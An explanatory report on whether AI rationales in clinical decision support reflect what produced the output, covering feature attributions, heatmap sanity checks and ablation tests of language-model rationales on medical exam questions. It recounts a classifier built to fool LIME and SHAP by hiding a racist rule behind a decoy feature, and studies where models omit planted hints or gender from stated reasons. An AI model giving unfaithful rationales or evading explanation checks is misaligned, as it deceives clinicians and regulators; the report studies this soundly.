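# Regulating AI explanations in clinical decision support when the stated rationale may not be causal

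## What is an AI explanation in clinical decision support, and when is it not causal?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a health professional patient-specific information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It can be as simple as a pharmacy system that warns of an interaction between two drugs, or it can be a statistical model that estimates, for example, how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals use these models widely. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied a commercial sepsis model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used its second version, and more than 100 organisations still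 used the first.

A bare score is hard to act on, so many products display a reason next to it. This reason is called the rationale, and it comes in several forms. Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output, and the screen usually shows the top few as a ranked list. On an X-ray or scan, the same idea produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the regions that supposedly mattered. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, write their rationales in sentences, which can follow the answer as a justification or come before it as step-by-step text called a chain of thought. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) adds the counterfactual, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output.

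Other tools cite outside sources. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes one for end-stage kidney disease. The software lists treatment options, names the practice guideline behind them, shows how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria and flags any missing data. Language models can do something similar by retrieving documents and citing them. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists this method alongside feature attribution and written explanation.

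Whether a rationale is causal depends more on how it is produced than on its form. In a points-based score, the rationale is the calculation, which anyone can redo. A neural network has no such simple calculation to show, so developers run a second procedure to estimate which inputs mattered. A language model's written rationale is more text generated by the same model. Neither the estimate nor the text necessarily matches the computation that produced the recommendation.

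### Faithful, plausible, medically sound

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the model's output. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urged researchers to distinguish the two, since many papers claimed one and measured the other. Medicine needs a third property, medical soundness. An explanation is medically sound if its facts and inferences would justify the recommendation, whether or not the model used them.

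An explanation can be plausible, medically correct, or faithful to the model's reasoning, and each can hold without the others. For example, developers might train a program on explanations written by doctors, then attach it to a separate diagnostic model. The program learns to write what doctors write, so its text is plausible, but nothing ties that text to how the diagnostic model reached its diagnosis. The text can also be fluent but medically wrong.

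Suppose a chest X-ray model has learned to associate one machine with sicker patients. The rationale "this image came from machine 4" would be faithful, but no doctor would accept it as evidence of pneumonia. Now suppose a dosing tool recommends less of a drug because local prescribers usually give less, while its rationale cites a real interaction that the reader has never heard of and does not believe. That rationale is medically sound but neither faithful nor plausible.

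Plausibility also depends on the user's knowledge and biases, according to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), which treats it as something researchers can measure by asking users. A doctor can check an explanation's medical soundness against the chart and a textbook, but nobody can judge its faithfulness by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who already understood the model would not need an explanation.

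They also warn that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. In their thought experiment, software highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because they trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, even though none of the highlights show what the model used.

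That leaves experiments on the model, usually ablation tests, in which a researcher removes an input or a reasoning step and observes whether the output changes. These tests are proxies for faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree, for a given model, task and type of input, because every explanation simplifies and a determined tester can always find a counterexample. There is evidence of unfaithful explanations in medicine. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial language models on medical exam questions and found that redacting what a reasoning step relied on changed the answer only about one time in ten.

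### Two meanings of "not causal"

People who complain that an AI explanation "isn't causal" can mean two different things: that the stated reason did not cause the software's output, or that the factor it names does not cause the patient's disease or outcome.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how the two come apart in a single calculation. They worked with Shapley values, a popular kind of feature attribution borrowed from game theory. The method reveals a patient's features one at a time, records how much each one shifts the model's expected output, and averages over every possible order. The catch is what to assume about the features not yet revealed. The "interventional" version breaks the link between known and unknown features. For a linear model, the score of feature *i* is then

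φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where βᵢ is the model's weight for that feature, xᵢ is the patient's value and μᵢ is the average value. A feature with zero weight scores zero. The "observational" version lets known features inform the guess about unknown ones, so a feature that the model never uses can earn credit through its correlation with one that it does use.

Researchers trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but deliberately excluded body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero observational score. A clinician reading the observational scores would therefore see body mass index as a reason for the prediction, even though the model hadn't used it.

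In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a drug response, the observational list recovered more of those 40 than the interventional list did, because it spread credit among correlated genes. This helps a biologist choose what to test next, but it does not prove that any single gene affects the response. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two approaches depends on the purpose, and that explanations that are true to the model suit most uses of explainable AI.

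The best-known medical case concerns the second meaning. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. A rule-learning program found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but asthma itself does not protect patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

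The project's neural networks were never used on patients, though people often retell this as the story of a dangerous neural network. On one dataset the networks clearly beat logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scoring 0.86 against 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. But the team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to repair that problem, but worried about other patterns they could not see, perhaps one involving pregnancy, if pregnant patients also got extra care. In the readable models, anyone could see the asthma rule and fix it. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer readable model to 14,199 patients from the same project, the asthma effect appeared again, and they suggested deleting the term or redrawing its curve by hand.

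*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) disputes that diagnosis. It argues that the model correctly predicted how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, but the model's users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive if sent home. On this view, changing the weight for asthma doesn't fix the underlying error, which is using a predictive model to answer a causal question. That seems right, and it also shows why the readable model was useful. Its explanation, "asthma lowers risk", was medically unsound but faithful to the model, so doctors could see that something had gone wrong.

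Treatment often leaves patterns like this in clinical data. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* reports that the risk of death in pneumonia patients jumps at certain levels of blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure, although untreated risk would probably rise smoothly. This is probably because doctors start different treatments at different levels.

For the regulation of explanations, the main concern is the first meaning, that the stated rationale is not what produced the AI's output. A doctor can object to bad medicine in a faithful explanation, but an unfaithful explanation that is medically sound gives the doctor nothing to object to.

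### A worked example: the scan that was already ordered

In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath, two weeks after a hip replacement, with a heart rate of 115. The first doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. He orders a CT scan, types a note recording the order, and goes off shift. When a second doctor opens the chart, a CDS tool displays a likely pulmonary embolism "because of recent surgery and a fast heart rate".

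Suppose the model's estimate is 80%. In an ablation test, an engineer deletes the surgery and the heart rate from the record, and the estimate drops to 77%. She then restores them and deletes the scan order instead, and the estimate drops to 25%. The scan order had a much larger effect on the estimate, but the rationale did not include it.

The second doctor can't run that test. She can check the stated reasons, and they hold up. The operation is in the record and the monitor reads 115. Both are respectable grounds for suspicion: *Diagnostic management of acute pulmonary embolism*, which pooled data on 28,305 patients with a suspected clot, includes recent surgery in its prediction model. So the rationale is plausible, and it is medically sound as a reason to investigate further. (Heart rate, incidentally, is a sign of embolism and not a cause. That is fine for diagnosis, which needs good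 signs.)

A very careful doctor might notice that the stated reasons don't add up to "likely" on the Wells score, a standard checklist for embolism. Recent surgery and a heart rate above 100 are worth 1.5 points each, for a total of 3, and "likely" requires more than 4. These reasons reach "likely" only with the 3 further points given when the clinician judges embolism at least as probable as any other diagnosis. But the second doctor may well add those points herself, partly because the screen already shows "likely".

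The tool's estimate rose because her colleague ordered the scan, so it gives her no independent evidence for his suspicion. By treating it as confirmation, she counts his suspicion twice. The estimate would have risen just the same if he had ordered the scan on the wrong chart. An identical patient whom nobody yet suspected of having the condition would have scored 25%, so the tool helps least before anyone suspects the condition, which is when a doctor most needs it.

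Real systems come close to this. *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria* (Zhang, Rameau and colleagues, 2022) describes software that calculates the Wells score from hospital records. The software has no access to the doctor's judgement, so Zhang and colleagues gave all 202 patients in their study the 3 points for clinical judgement because someone had ordered a scan. With those points, a patient with surgery and a fast heart rate scores 6, which counts as "likely". Unlike the invented tool, the paper states this assumption. The scan order is also weaker evidence than it looks, since only 26 of the 202 patients had a clot.

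Machine-learning models can learn the same signal from data without anyone programming it in. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only demographics, admission details and billing records of the tests and drugs clinicians ordered on the first day. The data included no test results. The best model scored 0.89 at predicting death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full medical record. They infer that much of the apparent skill of such models may come from clinicians' own judgments, as reflected in their orders. This could mislead when a doctor orders a test because she fears a serious condition and the result comes back normal, but the model still reports high risk because of the order. The first version of the sepsis model that Wong and colleagues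 discuss used antibiotics as predictors, though a doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect the infection.

Lasko and colleagues point out that a radiologist also wants to know who ordered a film and why, and they see no reason to deny a model the same information. This is a fair point, because an order from an experienced doctor does carry information. The fault in the embolism example is that the rationale omits the order and lists two other factors instead.

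### Why regulators care

Regulators expect the professional to catch the software's mistakes. US law does not regulate CDS as a device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That requirement is a response to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. According to the FDA, this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared, and it grows when time is short.

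A displayed rationale can help a doctor make a decision and notice when the model has gone wrong. If the rationale is medically sound, she can reach a defensible decision from it even if it doesn't reflect how the model produced its output. But in that case she can't rely on it to find the model's errors, because it may leave out what caused them.

Four legal ideas decide what a regulator can do about this.

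In US law, a *medical device* includes software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, preventing, curing or mitigating disease, unless an exclusion applies. The FDA counts software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. An embolism alert would very probably be a device too.

The *intended purpose*, called intended use in US law, is what the manufacturer says the device is for. It determines which claims the manufacturer must prove. A company that sells a tool for detecting embolism must show that the tool detects embolism, but this does not show that the tool's rationales are faithful.

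In the United States, *labelling* is the written, printed or graphic matter that accompanies a device. False or misleading labelling makes the device "misbranded", which is an offence. The European equivalent of labelling is the label together with the instructions for use.

*Premarket review* is the examination of a device before its maker may sell it. In the United States, some devices need full approval and some are exempt. Others need only a notification called a 510(k), in which the maker typically argues that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In Europe, independent bodies designated by governments do much of this review.

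## Do heatmaps and feature scores show what a diagnostic model used?

Most of the AI devices that regulators have authorised analyse images or signals, such as X-rays and heart tracings. Tests since 2018 show that heatmaps and feature scores often fail to show what the model used, even though both are calculated from the model itself. Even when they do show it, they may not help a doctor spot an error.

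### How a gradient heatmap works

The simplest heatmap uses a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. The software calculates this for every pixel of an X-ray and colours the pixels with the largest values.

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much that input contributed to it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a linear model with two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂) for every patient, so an input that is zero for one patient, and therefore added nothing to the output, can still get a high value. Some methods therefore multiply the gradient by the input. Another, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

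Most of the medical studies use Grad-CAM, which works on a coarser grid. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, describe how it works in a common type of chest X-ray network:

1. The network reduces a 320 × 320 pixel image to a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell holds 1,024 numbers, one for each pattern that the network has learned to detect.
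2. The software takes the gradient of the score for a finding, such as pneumonia, with respect to each pattern and averages it over the grid. This gives one weight per pattern.
3. In each cell, it multiplies the 1,024 numbers by their weights and adds them up.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid back over the X-ray and colours it.

In this type of network, the 100 totals from step 3 add up exactly to the model's score, minus a fixed constant. So the map accurately shows where the evidence was. But each total combines 1,024 patterns into one number, so a red patch over the left lung could mean the network detected fluid, a blurred edge or a wire. Step 4 also discards any evidence against the finding.

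### How a Shapley score splits credit

A Shapley calculation with two features averages over only two orders, so an example is easy to work through by hand.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of dying in hospital, and two kidney measures, creatinine and urea, are available. The average risk is 20%. The model adds 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of creatinine above average and gives urea no weight. The two measures usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. A patient is one standard deviation above average on both, so the model predicts 30%. The explanation has to divide the extra 10 points between creatinine and urea.

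If the observational version reveals urea first, the high value means creatinine is probably about 0.8 standard deviations above average, so the expected prediction rises from 20% to 28%. Revealing creatinine then adds only the remaining 2 points, bringing the prediction to 30%.

| Order of revealing | Credit to creatinine | Credit to urea |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, then urea | 10 | 0 |
| Urea, then creatinine | 2 | 8 |
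| Average (the Shapley score) | 6 | 4 |

The screen would attribute 4 of the 10 points to urea, even though the model doesn't use it. A doctor who knows that the patient's urea is high because of bleeding in the gut might subtract those 4 points and settle on 26%, but the model would still predict 30% if urea were deleted from the record. If the creatinine result turned out to be a lab error and the true value was average, correcting it would lower the prediction by all 10 points, not just the 6 attributed to creatinine.

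The interventional version gives the right scores here, 10 and 0, but to break the link between the two features, the software must feed the model made-up patients, such as one with very high urea and average creatinine. This is harmless with a simple model, but a complex model may produce strange outputs for combinations absent from its training data, and the scores will reflect those outputs.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how someone could exploit this. SHAP is a popular set of tools for estimating Shapley scores. LIME is a related method that alters a case many times at random and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish real cases from altered ones, then built a classifier that used it. The classifier classified real people by race alone, but used an irrelevant feature whenever the detector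 flagged a case as altered.

On data about criminal defendants, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every person tested, although the classifier was built to follow a racist rule. The same trick worked on SHAP for 84% of defendants when the classifier used one irrelevant feature as a decoy, and for 67% when it used two. The version built to deceive SHAP also followed the racist rule less consistently, for only 91% of defendants. None of the data was medical, and the trick needs a developer who intends to deceive. Still, a regulator can't run SHAP on a submitted model and treat an innocent-looking list of features as proof of what the model used.

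### Scrambled networks and radiologists' outlines

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A faithful heatmap should then change completely. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients along the way, and from its combination with Grad-CAM barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative scores became scrambled almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the pictured bird in the heatmap.

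A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise meaningless pairings of images and labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the images.

These tests also have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

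Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the scrambling test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Five of eight methods failed on images of collapsed lungs, and two failed on images of pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation passed on both, although it had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. The pass mark may partly explain the difference, because Arun and colleagues only required the map after scrambling to differ from the original as much as two different patients' maps differ from each other.

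They also compared the heatmaps with outlines of the disease, using a score that rewards covering the outlined area and penalises marking anything outside it. For collapsed lungs, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, where 1 is perfect. A network trained specifically to draw outlines scored 0.404. A single average outline, the same for every patient, scored 0.142. Only one method was significantly better than the average outline, and it was among those that failed the scrambling test.

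Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, added a human comparison. One group of radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group marked the same findings as a benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods tested, but the hottest point on its heatmap landed inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point chosen by the benchmark radiologists, and 65.9% less often for lung lesions. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but the hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. For two of the ten findings, though, Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped with the outlines more than the benchmark radiologists' markings did.

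Heatmaps seem to be less accurate on scans made of many slices. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none marked the core of the lesion.

Comparing a heatmap with an outline of the tumour can't prove that the heatmap is unfaithful. If the map misses the tumour, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network wasn't using the tumour. Saporta and colleagues say they could not tell which.

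### What the 2026 studies add

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested both possibilities on 1,345 mammogram views with cancer. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour. The peak of the Grad-CAM map landed on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of non-dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones. Differences between the cancers, mainly more calcifications (clusters of tiny specks) in dense breasts, explained about half of that gap.

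Jaheen then ran an ablation test, replacing the most highlighted pixels with values blended from their neighbours, and compared this with replacing the least highlighted ones. Replacing the most highlighted pixels lowered the model's score more in at least 94% of views. This is a weak test, but most maps passed it even though nearly half of the Grad-CAM peaks had missed the cancer. When Jaheen erased the cancers themselves, the results showed that the networks relied on them less in dense breasts. So at least some of the maps that missed the cancer were probably correct in showing that the network was using something else.

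The result of an ablation test also depends on how the researcher removes parts of the image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared several ways of doing this with breast MRI scans. When they painted the parts an unnaturally dark black, Grad-CAM scored hardly better than a random map (0.347 against 0.355, where lower is better). When they made the network skip those parts instead, Grad-CAM scored far better than random (0.336 against 0.512). They attribute the first result to the altered images being unlike those the network was trained on, the same weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited. Their network was only moderately accurate, but a company testing its own product could clearly get a flattering or unflattering result depending on the removal method it chose.

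Chapagai and colleagues examined whether a heatmap can warn that a particular output is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them there, at a second US hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms. The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest.

At the original hospital, this measure separated correct flags from false alarms no better than chance (0.5) for one network (0.484) and barely better for the other (0.524). The networks' own confidence did better, at 0.646 and 0.660. In Hanoi, the chest measure carried some information for one network, but the relationship was the reverse of that at the original hospital. Adding the heatmap to an error detector calibrated at the original hospital therefore made it worse. LIME and SHAP also failed to identify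 errors reliably.

This study measured only whether the heatmaps highlighted the chest, not whether they highlighted the right part of the lung, and it did not test how radiologists would use them. But its explanation is convincing. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence, and that evidence is usually in the chest, just as it is when the network is right.

### Why heatmaps can still help developers

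In the first year of the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and found that they lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. This happened because the COVID-19 images in the training data came mostly from scientific publications and websites, while the others came from a single US hospital, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease.

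Heatmaps helped show what the networks had picked up, often highlighting the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the side markers between positive and negative images, which shifted the networks' predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. They concluded that developers should have to use explainable AI before deployment, partly because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, so external tests miss them.

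This is a strong argument for using heatmaps to debug a model, but it doesn't extend to showing them to doctors. A developer looks through hundreds of maps for a pattern. If many of them highlight a marker in the corner of the image, she can test whether the model relies on it by moving the marker. If it doesn't, she has lost an afternoon. A doctor has one map for one patient and can't run that experiment, so she needs that particular map to be right.

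Heatmaps also give better grounds for doubting a model than for trusting it. Heat on a side marker is a good reason to worry, but the false alarms that Chapagai and colleagues studied had heat on the lung, so heat there is a poor reason to trust the model. Similarly, Saporta's team says in Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

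Even developers who check heatmaps will miss some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that in one public COVID-19 collection, differences in sharpness and contrast could reveal the diagnosis. Those are properties of the whole image, so a heatmap can't pinpoint them.

### Should developers use interpretable models instead?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin stresses that the explanation such a model provides is faithful to what the model computes. In the kidney example, a doctor could see directly from the model that it gives 10 points per standard deviation of creatinine and none for urea.

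Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them, and argues that developers who understand a model can find its faults and improve it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that for high-stakes decisions developers should always aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and that most never try. Neural networks beat logistic regression in the 1990s pneumonia project, but this is only a partial counterexample because developers now have interpretable models that are better than logistic regression. Rudin's demand seems reasonable for tables of lab results and vital signs, at least to the extent that every developer should have to compare a black box with an interpretable model.

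*No silver bullet* points out that there is no rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and argues that even the models usually called interpretable need explaining. A decision tree, for example, becomes hard to follow when it grows from four questions to four hundred.

Images are a bigger problem. A creatinine level means the same thing in every patient, but the pixel in row 90, column 140 may show a rib in one and lung in the next. Because of this, when DeGrave and colleagues tried logistic regression on X-rays, they had to use 1,024 features from a neural network instead of the pixels, so only the last step was readable. The simpler model also lost just as much performance at new hospitals.

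Some researchers build the explanation into the image network itself. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a classifier designed to show how it used each patch of an image. Scrambling the classifier's weights changes its maps, as it should. The maps faithfully show which patches theMODEL used, but the doctor still has to guess what it detected in them. The networks with exact Grad-CAM maps have the same limitation, and those maps did not reveal which findings were wrong.

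Free text falls in between. Words have meanings, so a model could give each one points. But to read "no sign of embolism" correctly, a model has to combine words, which makes a list of word scores less informative. A developer could have a language model extract the facts from a note and pass them to a points-based score. The doctor could then check the score, but would still need to know whether the language model had read the note correctly.

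## Do written rationales from language models show what produced the answer?

Written rationales often don't show what produced the answer. On medical exam questions, researchers can usually delete a fact that a language model gave as a reason and still get the same answer. Models that follow a planted hint also often leave it out of their rationales. But these tests have faults, and some of the low scores are due as much to the exam questions as to the models.

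### Why the rationale and the answer can differ

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. For each one, it calculates how likely every possible next word is, given the instructions, the question and whatever it has written so far. The answer and the rationale come from different calculations, so they need not depend on the same facts.

When a model writes its answer before its rationale, the rationale can't have produced the answer. The answer is already in the text, so the model writes the kind of justification that usually follows such an answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it. But the question is still part of the model's input, and the model may compute the answer from it, whatever the chain contains.

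*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) includes a causal diagram in which the question, the model's training, the instructions and chance all influence both the answer and the explanation, but not necessarily in the same way. The paper cites an experiment by Matton and colleagues in which models chose between two candidates for a nursing job. The models consistently favoured women, even after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. The models' explanations cited qualifications and never mentioned gender.

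Researchers first developed these tests outside medicine. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with prompt features that the explanations never mentioned (recounted in Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short to see what answer the model would give, a method that *MamaReason* (2026) contrasts with reading the saved text. In 2025, Anthropic studied reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. These models disclosed using a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases (reported in Basu and Chakraborty, 2026, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*).

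### A simple faithfulness score

A hospital can't scramble the weights of a commercial language model, as researchers did to test heatmaps, but it can change the question and ask again. The simplest measure based on this is the share of stated reasons whose removal changes the answer:

score = (stated reasons whose removal changes the answer) ÷ (all stated reasons)

Suppose a 58-year-old man wakes with a hot, swollen big toe. A CDS tool has to choose between gout and an infected joint, and it answers "gout" with four reasons. An engineer deletes each reason from the record, one at a time, restoring it before deleting the next, and then makes two more deletions.

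| Deleted from the record | Did the rationale mention it? | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| The pain began overnight | Yes | Gout |
| The joint is the big toe | Yes | Infected joint |
| The patient's uric acid is high | Yes | Gout |
| He takes a diuretic, which can raise uric acid | Yes | Gout |
| Both the uric acid result and the diuretic | Yes | Infected joint |
| He takes allopurinol, a drug for gout | No | Infected joint |

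Only one of the four stated reasons changes the answer when deleted on its own, so the score is 1/4, or 0.25.

The last two rows don't count towards the score, but they show what it misses. The uric acid result and the diuretic each look irrelevant only because the other is still there. The allopurinol is a more serious problem because it means somebody has already treated this man for gout, and the tool relied on that earlier judgement without mentioning it, as with the scan order in the embolism example. The score tests only the reasons the tool states, so even a perfect 1.0 would not rule out an unstated one.

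### Deleting the facts a rationale cites

Afolabi and colleagues ran this kind of test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 questions from MedQA, a set modeled on the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and had to attach an exact quotation from the question to each step. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with the word "REDACTED" and asked again. They did not edit the model's written reasoning.

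The average scores were 0.10 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Claude and 0.11 for Gemini. Deletions also corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which the paper takes as a further sign that the stated reasons were not the real ones. For ChatGPT the rates were 31% and 5%, but it had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so the deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected. Overall, the deletions made all three models slightly less accurate.

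*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six other models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts it cited as the basis for its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. On average, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was lowest for symptoms, at 19.2%, and highest for anatomical findings, at 31.8%.

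Most surprisingly, correct answers scored lower than wrong ones (0.212 against 0.398). The suggested explanation is that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

There is a duller explanation. If a model is barely leaning towards an answer, almost any edit can tip it, and models are probably less settled on the questions they get wrong. A good control would be a harmless edit. Bolla and colleagues didn't use one for this purpose, but they ran a separate rephrasing test in which GPT-4o-mini reworded each question three times while keeping every clinical detail. Putting the two sets of results side by side gives a rough comparison:

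| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For the bottom three models, deleting a stated reason changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. This isn't a perfect control, because rewording changes the whole question and a deletion changes only part of it. But it suggests that many of the concepts counted as causal were not, and that the true scores are even lower. It also makes the gap between right and wrong answers hard to interpret.

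In the rephrasing test, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer on one of the three rewordings of a case about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. If the phrasing of a note helps determine the diagnosis, a rationale that lists only clinical facts is incomplete.

The stated reasons also varied when the question stayed the same. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times. Depending on the model, 73% to 96% of the runs gave the same answer, but the lists of cited concepts from any two runs overlapped by only 3% to 13%. Some of this variation is probably in naming, since a model may write "cardiac anomalies" once and "heart defect" the next time. The reasoning text as a whole stayed fairly similar. Different models agreed on 81% of answers but shared under 9% of the concepts, so a second model reaching the same answer does not confirm the first one's reasons.

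### Unused, or just redundant?

Jiang and colleagues point out that the main weakness of deleting one item at a time is that it can't distinguish an unnecessary reason from one that duplicates information still in the question. Exam questions contain many duplicates because their writers supply several clues to the same diagnosis.

An example from Afolabi and colleagues shows how badly this can distort the score. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells with large microbe-filled cavities. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence of the question still mentioned his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, the silver hair and the blood cells would have been enough to identify the syndrome. A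 good paediatrician would cite the infections as a reason but would give the same answer without them.

Experimental evidence suggests that redundancy affects how often removing a sentence from a model's written reasoning changes its answer. Basu and Chakraborty removed sentences and asked for the answer again, using artificial tasks with 100 examples each. The clues in these tasks either agreed or conflicted, as in a film review that praises the story and condemns the acting. Removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time with a single clue and 35% of the time with conflicting clues. The rate rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for an open model from OpenAI.

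So the same model can look faithful or unfaithful depending on whether the evidence is one-sided. This may also help explain why correct answers scored low. In Bolla and colleagues' results, scores rose with question difficulty, and in easy questions all the evidence points the same way.

A low score therefore shows that the answer didn't depend on any one of the stated reasons, but it doesn't prove that those reasons are false. A doctor needs to know when an answer doesn't depend on a stated reason. If she reads "gout, because uric acid is high" and then discovers that the lab mixed up the samples, she may assume that the tool would now answer differently, but in the invented case it would give the same answer.

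### Changing a fact or editing the reasoning

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by changing a fact instead of deleting it. The right answer may stay the same, but a rationale based on the question should reflect the new fact.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on edited questions from four medical question sets. They changed "reports fever" to "does not report fever", swapped "acute" and "chronic" or "mild" and "severe", and changed patients' ages and sexes. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model could therefore reasonably keep its answer, so the main test was whether its reasoning reflected the change.

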